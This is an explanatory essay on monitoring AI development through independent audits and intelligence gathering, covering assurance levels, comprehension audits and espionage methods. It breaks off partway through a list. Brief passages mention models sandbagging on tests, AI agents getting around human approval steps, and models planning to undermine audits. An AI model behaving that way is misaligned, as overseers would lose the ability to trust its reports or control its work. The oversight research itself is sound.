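# Auditing and Espionage as Ways to Monitor AI Development Beyond Compute Controls

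## What has to be monitored and what counting chips leaves out

Monitoring AI development means checking what the builders of AI models are doing without relying on their word. Most proposals start with hardware. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both run on specialised chips. Governments track these chips because frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable models, need enormous numbers of them.

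Authorities can learn a good deal about AI development by counting chips, but some dangerous work needs hardly any chips, and other dangerous work happens on chips they have already counted. Independent auditors, who work inside AI companies with permission, and intelligence agencies, which gather information without it, could provide some of the missing information.

### Why regulators start with chips

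AI progress has three technical inputs: compute (computing power), data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute to an engine and data to its fuel. Algorithms include the design of the network and the method for training it. Skilled people have to supply all three.

The inputs can partly replace one another, which causes most of the problems described below. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million, on better chips, to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but they don't dispute that better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute.

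Regulators prefer compute to data and algorithms because chips, unlike the other two, can't be copied. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that matter: large AI projects are detectable because they fill data centres and draw a great deal of power, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making the chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

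The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Compute controls are rules that track, limit or license AI chips, data centres or large training runs. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. It has repeatedly had to extend the rules, because a Chinese company could rent American chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. To address this, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries,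 according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving such customers must also identify their end users.

Even locating chips already relies on intelligence work. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner also interviews a researcher who lists the sources that American enforcers use: trade and licensing data, industry tips, voluntary disclosures, checks on overseas buyers, and all kinds of intelligence.

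*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a more ambitious regime, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all sizeable clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At threefold, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At sixtyfold, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Without restrictions on research, states would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch such runs, and it would soon cover clusters too small to find.

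### How few chips a new idea takes

Whether chip controls also slow the invention of better algorithms depends on how much compute that work takes. If it took a giant data centre, the controls would slow it too.

An earlier study by the same researcher, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), tried to measure this. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study used these two models because their developers had published so much about how they built them. For the paper that introduced each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of arithmetic operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them. Every model in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly every current language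 model, was trained on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, but two of those nine still needed hundreds of H100-equivalents for a short time, because they were methods for spreading work over many chips. Barnett therefore tested separate hypothetical caps on hardware speed and total operations. The first was set at the speed of 8 H100s, and the second at the total operations that went into GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

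Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a cluster of eight H100s is about one part in 2.5 million of that total. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. They have reasons to want research restricted, but the count rests on published figures that anyone can check.

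The "half" figure looks less firm than it sounds. Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the eight from 2024. Of those 23, 14 fit within 8 H100s. The record of total operations is more complete. Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ operations, roughly GPT-2's total, but that is the older half. The newest of those 18 dates from November 2023, and seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²².

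Barnett found that, excluding innovations that used negligible operations, total operations per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and hardware speed by about 2.1. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s. A thousand chips are much easier to notice than eight, but they are still a very small share of the world's stock. Barnett estimates that such compute budgets are between a tenth and a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

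Real compute use was surely higher than the study's estimates, because published papers leave out failed experiments and the study could not cover unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner. The study also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Post-training has generally needed much less compute than pretraining.

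The most important caveat for monitoring is that many ideas work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, so somebody has to test them again with many more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives scale an even larger role. An earlier estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed or swapped its improvements, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including other papers' results for the remaining improvements still left the total below a factor of 100.

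Most of the rest, they argue, appears only at large scale. At an easy performance target, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced; at a harder target, it needed 29 times less. Their largest model had only 29 million weights, while the biggest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, so their conclusions about frontier scale are extrapolations. If they hold, a hidden group with eight chips could discover a good idea but would get little out of it. The group would need a big cluster to confirm the idea and benefit from it, and chip tracking is good at finding big clusters. Compute controls therefore seem to leave a wider gap for inventing algorithms than for using them.

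### What happens on chips that everyone knows about

The group might use someone else's large cluster or be a company that already owns one. Even a complete and accurate register of chips would not show what anyone does with them.

Counting a company's chips doesn't show how it uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users that year, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. This breakdown comes from figures on the company's spending, not from chip counts. Algorithmic research, which makes every compute threshold less effective over time, can therefore go on at enormous scale in known data centers.

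Deliberate misuse of declared chips is even harder to detect. Suppose a state registers a data centre for running existing models and secretly trains a forbidden one there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews possible checks. The data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could re-run a sample of it, but only on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Inspectors could also try to infer the work from outside signs such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the state is trying to fool them. A state could also split one large training run across several medium-sized sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips.

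Counting chips can also miss internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public hears of it. Barnett's 2026 paper notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few. If the model is good enough at AI research, the developer could make rapid progress on algorithms without a new training run that a regulator might notice.

Counting chips also doesn't reveal whether a model's weights have been stolen. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the trained model without having to train it, and the owner still has the same number of chips.

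A regulator who knew where every chip was still wouldn't know how a company tested its model or what it found. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public documents under what conditions a company ran its safety tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

### Auditors, spies and whom each could reach

Engineers, managers and sometimes officials know about each of these activities. Auditing and espionage differ in how they obtain that knowledge.

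A third-party audit requires the company's consent, and a contract or the law sets how much access the auditors get. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a process in which an outside body, with "deep, secure access to non-public information", rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and its systems and practices. Auditors may examine a model's internals, records of how the company divides its compute, and minutes of decisions, and they may interview staff. The full report goes to the company's board and executives and in some cases to a regulator, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

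Espionage means gathering secret information without its holder's consent. It is one kind of intelligence gathering, which also includes the use of satellite pictures and published material. An agency has access only to what it manages to get, such as intercepted messages, information from a recruited insider, or payment records that point to rented chips. The government that ordered the collection receives the findings and decides whether to share them. A spy usually can't ask follow-up questions and expect answers, as an auditor can, but may find things that no company would have shown an auditor.

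How much this difference matters depends on who is doing the hiding. Scher has three kinds of actor in mind:

- A secret state project, highly competent at security, perhaps with its own hidden data centres. Its existence may be unknown to the people meant to monitor it, and nobody invites auditors into a project that officially does not exist. Of the two methods only espionage could reach it.
- A known company, very good at building AI and generally law-abiding; Scher's examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek. Auditors could reach it, since it has an address and something to lose by refusing. Foreign spies could reach it too, and so could its own government's agencies where the law lets them.
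- A small rogue group, such as academics who carry on out of conviction after a ban. It has declared nothing, so no auditor has a reason to call. Intelligence agencies could find it in principle, though it leaves few traces unless its members publish their results, which people acting from conviction sometimes do. Scher expects such a group to progress slowly, if at all, barring a wholly new approach to AI.

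Researchers can reveal a secret AI project in ways that chips cannot. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and Barnett's 2026 paper suggests that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This will become less useful if AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects within several years, because a project would then have far fewer employees to interview, recruit as informants or notice missing.

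Opinions on what to do about this fall into four camps. Advocates of independent audits, including Brundage and colleagues, argue that qualified outsiders with deep access can give the public good reason to trust or distrust a company's claims. Others would rely on national intelligence agencies because they can look for undeclared projects. Scher and like-minded researchers want inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing) to work together under an international agreement. Sceptics argue that both auditors and spies would miss small clusters, copied weights and automated research.

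## The case for independent audits inside AI companies

Brundage and colleagues expect public sources to become less and less reliable for judging whether AI is safe. Companies run some models only in-house. They also withhold details of dangerous capabilities, partly because criminals can read safety reports too. As systems become more complicated, it gets harder to tell from an answer how the system reached it. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers are more likely to notice this if they can look inside the model.

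A regulator could demand the internal records, but interpreting them takes people who understand frontier models, and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough of these people. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have private firms do the audits and a public body oversee the firms. They borrow the idea from American accounting, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can discipline them. They also like that no single government office would control the scrutiny of AI.

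An AI company has the experts and records to audit itself, but it also has a product to release. Managers can press safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early, and even honest staff can talk each other out of their doubts. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that it makes no sense for companies to "check their own homework" on safety and security.

Hiring an outside firm doesn't help much if the firm is afraid of losing the client. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its accounting scandal, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies picked. This slightly overstates the problem, because British and American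 government institutes also test some models before release, though only with the companies' agreement. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, co-founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote this kind of auditing. He told Fortune that AVERI is a think tank and isn't trying to win big clients itself (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). He expects accounting and testing firms, or start-ups, to do most of the auditing. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so it has a commercial reason to want more of them.

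### Why auditors should look at the whole company

Most outside testing so far has looked at one model at a time. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed why auditors should examine the organisation instead. An accurate audit of a company's main product can still give a misleading picture of the company. The company may also use other versions, such as an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Engineers may connect the approved model to a new tool the week after the audit. The public product may be well defended while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could get the model without any of its safeguards.

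Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine three kinds of evidence: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and its use, and how people in the company make decisions. The hardware evidence covers some of what chip counting misses, because an auditor can ask which team used the chips last month and for what. If the company can't account for a large share of its computing, either it has lost track of its own work or it is hiding something.

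### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) is a grade for how much confidence an audit's access and methods justify. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, because an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are terrible. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The cost figures below are Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates.

An AAL-1 audit, which gives limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors send questions to several versions of one system, read its written reasoning and switch some safety filters on and off. They also get an organisation chart, signed statements and a few internal documents. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make limited attempts to break the safeguards and interview a few key staff. This can reveal capabilities that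 standard tests bring out, or an obvious mismatch between a company policy and the documents. The auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they can't rule out deliberate concealment or a model the company didn't mention.

An audit at AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors can partly see a model's internal workings, sample training and testing logs, and read records of computing use, past incidents and safety decisions. They interview people across the company, repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, which lets them catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that their samples are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them.

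An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit lasts for years and could cost several million dollars a year, paid by someone other than the company. Auditors have full access to every model, including its weights, and may examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. Software continuously monitors computing use and model behaviour. The audit should uncover most concealment, including any large undeclared training run. Auditors assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent, but they no longer assume that the company is honest.

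Auditing at AAL-4, very high assurance, is continuous, and the auditors assume that a rich and determined company will take every chance to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check the same facts. They use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, visit sites at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Rozenshtein and Brundage call the risk of such cheating the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AAL-4 should catch even fairly small hidden jobs, though not a trick that no expert has thought of. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" because rival states might one day need it to check an agreement.

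### Why start at the bottom

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their reasons are mostly practical. A few AAL-1 audits already existed by the end of 2025, and they count a review of an Anthropic risk report by the evaluation group METR among the first. For AAL-2, companies and auditors first had to agree on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets, which Brundage and colleagues expected to happen by mid-2026. They estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation. If governments demanded deeper audits than so few people could deliver, many of the audits would probably be rushed and shallow.

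This is an argument about capacity, and it doesn't make AAL-1 a good place to stop. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, and its conclusions soon go out of date. Auditors begin to see the dangers that chip counting misses, such as internal deployment, only at AAL-2.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-4 was not yet feasible but could be by late 2027 if large investments began soon. The hardest problem is completeness, because an auditor can check every document she receives and still not know what the company left out. An employee can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or disable a safeguard with a small edit, and neither act leaves much trace. Engineers are working on "proof of training", a way to show that a particular model came from a particular computation. Auditors could use it to add up what all the chips did and see whether anything was missing, but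 nobody can yet do this cheaply for a frontier model.

Auditors would also need to notice changes almost immediately, since engineers can alter a system in minutes. They would need access to nearly everything that a competitor or foreign spy would like to steal. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those months have passed, so auditors now have to allow for deception by the model as well as by the staff.

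### How an audit works

The auditors and the company first agree on exactly what the auditors will test. A claim like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test, and many companies' real claims are not much more precise. The contract sets the scope, and the auditors write down in advance which tests they will run and what results would count against the company. If the company has claimed almost nothing, the auditors can compare its conduct with the law, its own policies or good practice elsewhere.

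Then they need access, which comes in several kinds:

- Black-box access lets auditors put questions to a model and study the answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of how it works, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to other answers.
- White-box access adds the weights and all the internal calculations.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents and staff.

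Most outside evaluators have had only black-box access. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published AEF-1, a voluntary minimum standard. It covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the source code or the people who built the system. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard".

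To limit leaks, the company can have auditors work on its premises or on laptops that it monitors, and give each auditor a different part of the job. If the company refuses a request without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

Auditors need to keep some of their testing private from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on the questions. They can also add distinctive marker text to their test material, which helps them find out later whether a model has trained on it. They test the public version of a model to see whether its safeguards work, and a version without safeguards to see how much harm the model could do if those safeguards failed.

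Auditors then cross-check the list of models against the computing logs, the release checklist against the messages staff sent that week, and the written policy against what engineers describe in interviews. Falsifying one document is easy, but making the logs, budgets and staff accounts agree with it is much harder.

Before the report is final, the company may correct factual errors and add evidence, and the auditors record its objections. The full, private report gives the scope, assurance level, reasoning and recommended repairs. The auditors state publicly whether the published summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, so that it lapses or loses its grade when the company changes the system.

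### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that none of its unreleased models does unsupervised research. Nobody could check this claim by counting chips, and it would be a bold one to make in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues note that developers used the models Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

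The hardest word to define is "unsupervised". Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that the model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the output. But a person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The company might sign its statement in good faith and still be wrong by a stricter definition. Suppose the two sides agree that research counts as supervised only if a named person approved the plan beforehand and can explain the result afterwards.

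Auditors need records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track, and suggests that they share the most sensitive ones only with auditors or key officials. Several of these measures would help auditors, along with code reviews and interviews.

| Record | Would support the claim | Would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| List of what each AI system has permission to do | Unreleased models need a person's approval to start an experiment | An unreleased model can launch experiments by itself |
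| Computing use and job logs | Each research job leads back to a plan that a person approved | Agents started large jobs that nobody had requested |
| Code reviews | Reviewers asked questions and sent work back | Reviewers approved thousands of lines within seconds |
| Researchers' use of time | Staff spend more hours checking as AI output grows | Output multiplies while checking time falls |
| Major research decisions | A person chose the direction and gave reasons | Staff adopted a model's choice without discussion |
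| Incidents in which AI evaded controls | Staff investigated each case and found no unapproved research | An agent got around an approval step and carried on |
| Interviews | Someone on the team can explain the experiment | Nobody can explain it without asking the AI |

None of these is conclusive on its own. For example, a reviewer may approve code quickly because automated tests have already caught the mistakes. Chan and colleagues likewise think their measures work best in combination. They also think it helps auditors that AI systems leave much fuller logs of their work than human researchers do.

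For the interviews, Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", similar to a thesis defence. An auditor picks a piece of research, studies it and questions the team, who must answer without help from an AI. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was done. Nobody has to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because the whole field has trouble with that. If the team fails, it stops developing that piece of research and holds back any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors stationed inside the labs to run these sessions, and know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires anything similar. Such audits might be useful because, in their study of leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the volume of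 code grew.

At AAL-1, the auditors would have the company's signed statement and the models it chose to show them. They could test whether those models can do research alone. If the models can't, the statement is probably true of them. But the auditors would learn nothing about any model the company left out.

AAL-2 auditors would see computing records, a sample of logs and staff from several teams. They would have a good chance of discovering that busy researchers had slipped into approving whatever the model produced, which I think is more likely to make the claim false than a conspiracy is. But the auditors could easily miss a secret project in a team they hadn't sampled.

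At AAL-3, auditors can inspect every model and every large block of computing, so the secret team would have to explain what it was using its chips for. It might still hide a small project, since a few chips are easy to overlook in a fleet of a million. Engineers who had tampered with the monitoring system could hide more. AAL-4 auditors would look for such tampering and for small hidden jobs, but no one can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit.

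### Tools that reveal only the answer

A company may refuse access because auditors could leak what they read. One remedy is to have software check the secret material and report to the auditors only whether the company complied.

Auditors could use automated code review to check whether any part of the company's software lets an AI agent start an experiment without a person's approval. Both sides would first agree on the question and on a review program, which might itself be an AI model. The program would read the code on a sealed machine at the company and send out a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, an inspector whom both sides trust could look at the relevant lines.

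The auditors must also know that the code they review is the code the company runs. To show this, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the code. The reviewer can still make mistakes, and if the reviewer is an AI model, a dishonest company could plant text in the code to mislead it.

Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust. A company can use them to prove mathematically that a statement about its private data is true without revealing anything else about the data, and anyone can check the proof. But the calculations still require too much computing power for routine use on frontier models.

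Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, are closer to practical use. The non-profit OpenMined has tried them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets. The trial used only small models that weren't in commercial service. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, covers other methods, such as repeating a computation to check the result and using physical sensors.

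Some tools are much simpler, such as BenchRisk, a method Brundage describes for scoring the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to report whether a company's private tests are any good without publishing the questions. But all these tools can check only the code and data that somebody gives them.

### Companies that say no

Auditors can't inspect an organisation that keeps them out. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and describe current participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. They worry that careful companies will pay for audits while careless ones skip them. Customer pressure won't reach every company either, since some, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't put much priority on selling products. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues also knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

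Governments could start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, and lawmakers could later require audits more widely. These requirements could cover known companies that refuse audits today, but not secret state projects or rogue groups.

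## The case for relying on national intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies don't need consent, so they can look for the secret projects and rogue groups that auditors can't reach. They also already have trained staff and decades of practice at watching foreign weapons programmes, while the deepest kinds of audit still depend on unfinished tools.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which states could check one another's large AI projects. Three rely on equipment in or around the chips, much of which needs more research before anyone could trust it. The others rely on people: whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. A state could start the intelligence work immediately, without negotiating with anyone. Baker and colleagues also think the methods that rely on people could still work if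 a developer spread its training over many small machines, because such a large network would probably need many accomplices. They are less sure how much the agencies would find, and note that other countries would struggle to check what an agency reported.

Audits require consent, which matters most between rivals. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) saw little chance that China would let foreigners inspect its AI facilities for safety. They also thought that better intelligence could calm American fears as well as confirm them. Around 1960, many Americans wrongly believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, and Hannas and colleagues worried that hype about Chinese AI could set off an equally needless arms race.

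### What each kind of intelligence could reveal

Scher suggests that agencies begin by listing the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research. The agencies could then watch those on the list, much as they have searched for secret weapons programmes.

A human source, such as a recruited insider, can explain what a project is for, which a photograph of the building can't show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists some of the people a data centre needs, from researchers and operators to hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, and any of them might become a source. Agents could also notice when a leading researcher quits without explanation or stops going to conferences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a proposal to watch rivals' AI researchers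 for such changes. But a technician may know how much heat a building gives off and nothing about the model inside, and a state can keep most of its researchers nearly as ignorant by dividing the project into compartments. Informants also lie and exaggerate, especially when they are paid.

Intercepted calls and messages could reveal a job offer to a researcher, an order for networking equipment or a complaint about a crashed training run. Even if an agency can't decrypt the messages, it may learn who is contacting whom. But the staff of a careful project would avoid outside networks and talk in person. Intercepted messages are also often ambiguous, because people in ordinary laboratories complain about crashed training runs too.

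In cyber intelligence, an agency breaks into the project's computers instead of waiting to intercept a message. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that one flaw in Slack or the iPhone, unknown to the manufacturer, would be enough to get into most AI companies. An intruder could copy test results, source code and computing logs, which is much of what an auditor would ask for. Scher and Thiergart list hacking among the ways to judge the capability of a secret model that its developer uses only in-house, and they expected the method to be feasible within one to three years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that governments could use espionage to get access to a model and then test it themselves. However, an intruder sees only the machines she has reached, and defenders who notice her can plant false files.

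Financial records are useful because they can reveal who rents chips, while a chip register lists only the owners. Scher mentions that investigators might detect chip rentals and hiring through payments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, which governments could then compare with customs records. It cites a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. A rental bill shows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not whether the customer was training a forbidden model or running a chatbot. Some projects will also pay through shell companies, and a state can supply its own project with chips and salaries without using a foreign bank.

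Satellites and power data mostly help locate chips, so they add little to chip tracking. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat of a large data centre, and an agency could steal power grid records to estimate how much computing a site does. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may only catch large violations. A determined builder could put the data centre underground, pump its heat into a lake or hide it inside a power station.

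Open sources include scientific papers, news reports, job advertisements and social media posts. Scher expects them to expose people who break a rule openly. Baker and colleagues say outsiders might notice the effects of a secret model, such as a sudden military or scientific advance, but perhaps only after it has done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. If the developer uses the model only for its own AI research, outsiders may see nothing for a long time. When a researcher stops publishing, it may be a sign of secret work, or she may just have joined a company that doesn't let its staff publish.

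Scher argues that even weak or unreliable signals can be useful if they prompt a closer look. Suppose three specialists in model training stop publishing in the same spring, a company with no products rents 2,000 chips, and one of the three mentions the company in an intercepted message. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they would justify the expense and risk of recruiting someone inside the company.

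### Spying as the basis of deterrence

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, give intelligence agencies a bigger job than checking compliance. They think a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would frighten its rivals because it could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They expect the rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. Since every state would know this, none would dare to openly seek dominance.

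They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Sabotage could escalate in stages, and spying comes first because a saboteur has to know what to attack:

1. Spies collect a developer's messages and get into its staff's devices and its buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the finished model disappoints its owners.
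3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. The rival's armed forces attack data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This approach works only if a rival can find the project, work out that it is dangerous and act before the model is ready. If the project's leaders think they can finish unseen, the threat of sabotage won't deter them. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may also attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. Spies therefore have to work quickly and tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. This is difficult, and critics doubt that they could see enough in time.

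Hendrycks and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how hard it is to spy on a rival's AI project. They base much of their argument on the "relative ease" of such spying and of sabotage. Yet their table of AI's problems classes surveilling rival AI projects as "wicked", meaning that the problem changes as people try to solve it. The same table classes preparing cyberattacks on data centres as "tame", meaning that it has clear limits and a clear test of success. Perhaps understanding a project year after year is harder than breaking into it.

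They don't want states to rely on espionage alone. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which AI systems might one day conduct on site, reporting little more than whether the project complies. They expect inspections to matter more if AI development comes to need fewer chips and less centralisation. This concession is sensible because satellite images can easily reveal a giant compound in the desert but not a better algorithm.

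### Mapping Chinese AI research from public sources

An agency can recognise an unusual project only if it knows what a country's researchers normally do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, has tried to map this for China using only public information. Its lead analyst, William Hannas, used to be the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources.

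In their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues tried to identify who in China was working towards "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations. They collected the names of scientists and institutions from Chinese websites, conference programmes and academic journals, and built a database that links people through their workplaces, joint papers and citations. They also began work on a prototype "watchboard", software that searches the database, several large collections of papers and the internet for 100 to 200 keywords in Chinese and English, and alerts an analyst when it finds a match. The analysts also listed warning signs, including larger budgets, new buildings, concentrations of computing power, suspicious purchases and the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research.

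They described one early success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, which a worldwide survey in 2017 had dropped from its list of general AI projects. The team searched again in 2021 and found a revived AI institute with unusually many permanent or potentially permanent posts, and 93 papers the university had co-written with the technology company Tencent. They concluded that Xiamen was moving back towards general AI, although they didn't find a major programme there. Some of their evidence was weak, such as slides a humanities dean had co-written on the definition of general AI.

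The team at first failed to spot Wuhan's importance in AI research. In 2018 and 2019 China's national science foundation gave the average project on AI and the brain a little under $120,000. The team noticed that one scientist in Wuhan had received $10.2 million, but treated the grant as an outlier and left it out of their totals. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in the city in May 2021. They realised how much AI research Wuhan produced only when they ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers in Chinese journals. A school at Wuhan University had come first in 2015 and second in 2020.

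For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), Hannas and a partly new team checked whether Chinese scientists' claims about general AI matched their published work. The method had eight steps:

1. Choose search terms in Chinese and English.
2. Search the internet and the academic journals.
3. Have experts discard the papers that don't matter.
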